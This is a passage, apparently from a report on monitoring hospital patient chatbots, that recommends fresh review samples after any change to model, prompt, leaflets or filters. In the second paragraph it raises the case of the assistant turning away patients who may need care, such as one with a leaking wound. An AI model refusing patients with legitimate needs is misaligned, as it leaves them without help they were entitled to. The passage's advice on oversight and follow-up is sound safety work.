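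Chan and colleagues recommended continuing these reviews after a chatbot is finished, because later changes can introduce new problems. Cass added its new component to Tessa the same year. A hospital should therefore take a new sample after any change to the model, the prompt, the leaflets or the supplier's filters, and require its suppliers to announce such changes beforehand.

The ward should also sample the refusals and follow up some of those patients. It could check whether patients the assistant turned away phoned within the next day, and call a few of those who did not, because one of them may still have a leaking wound.
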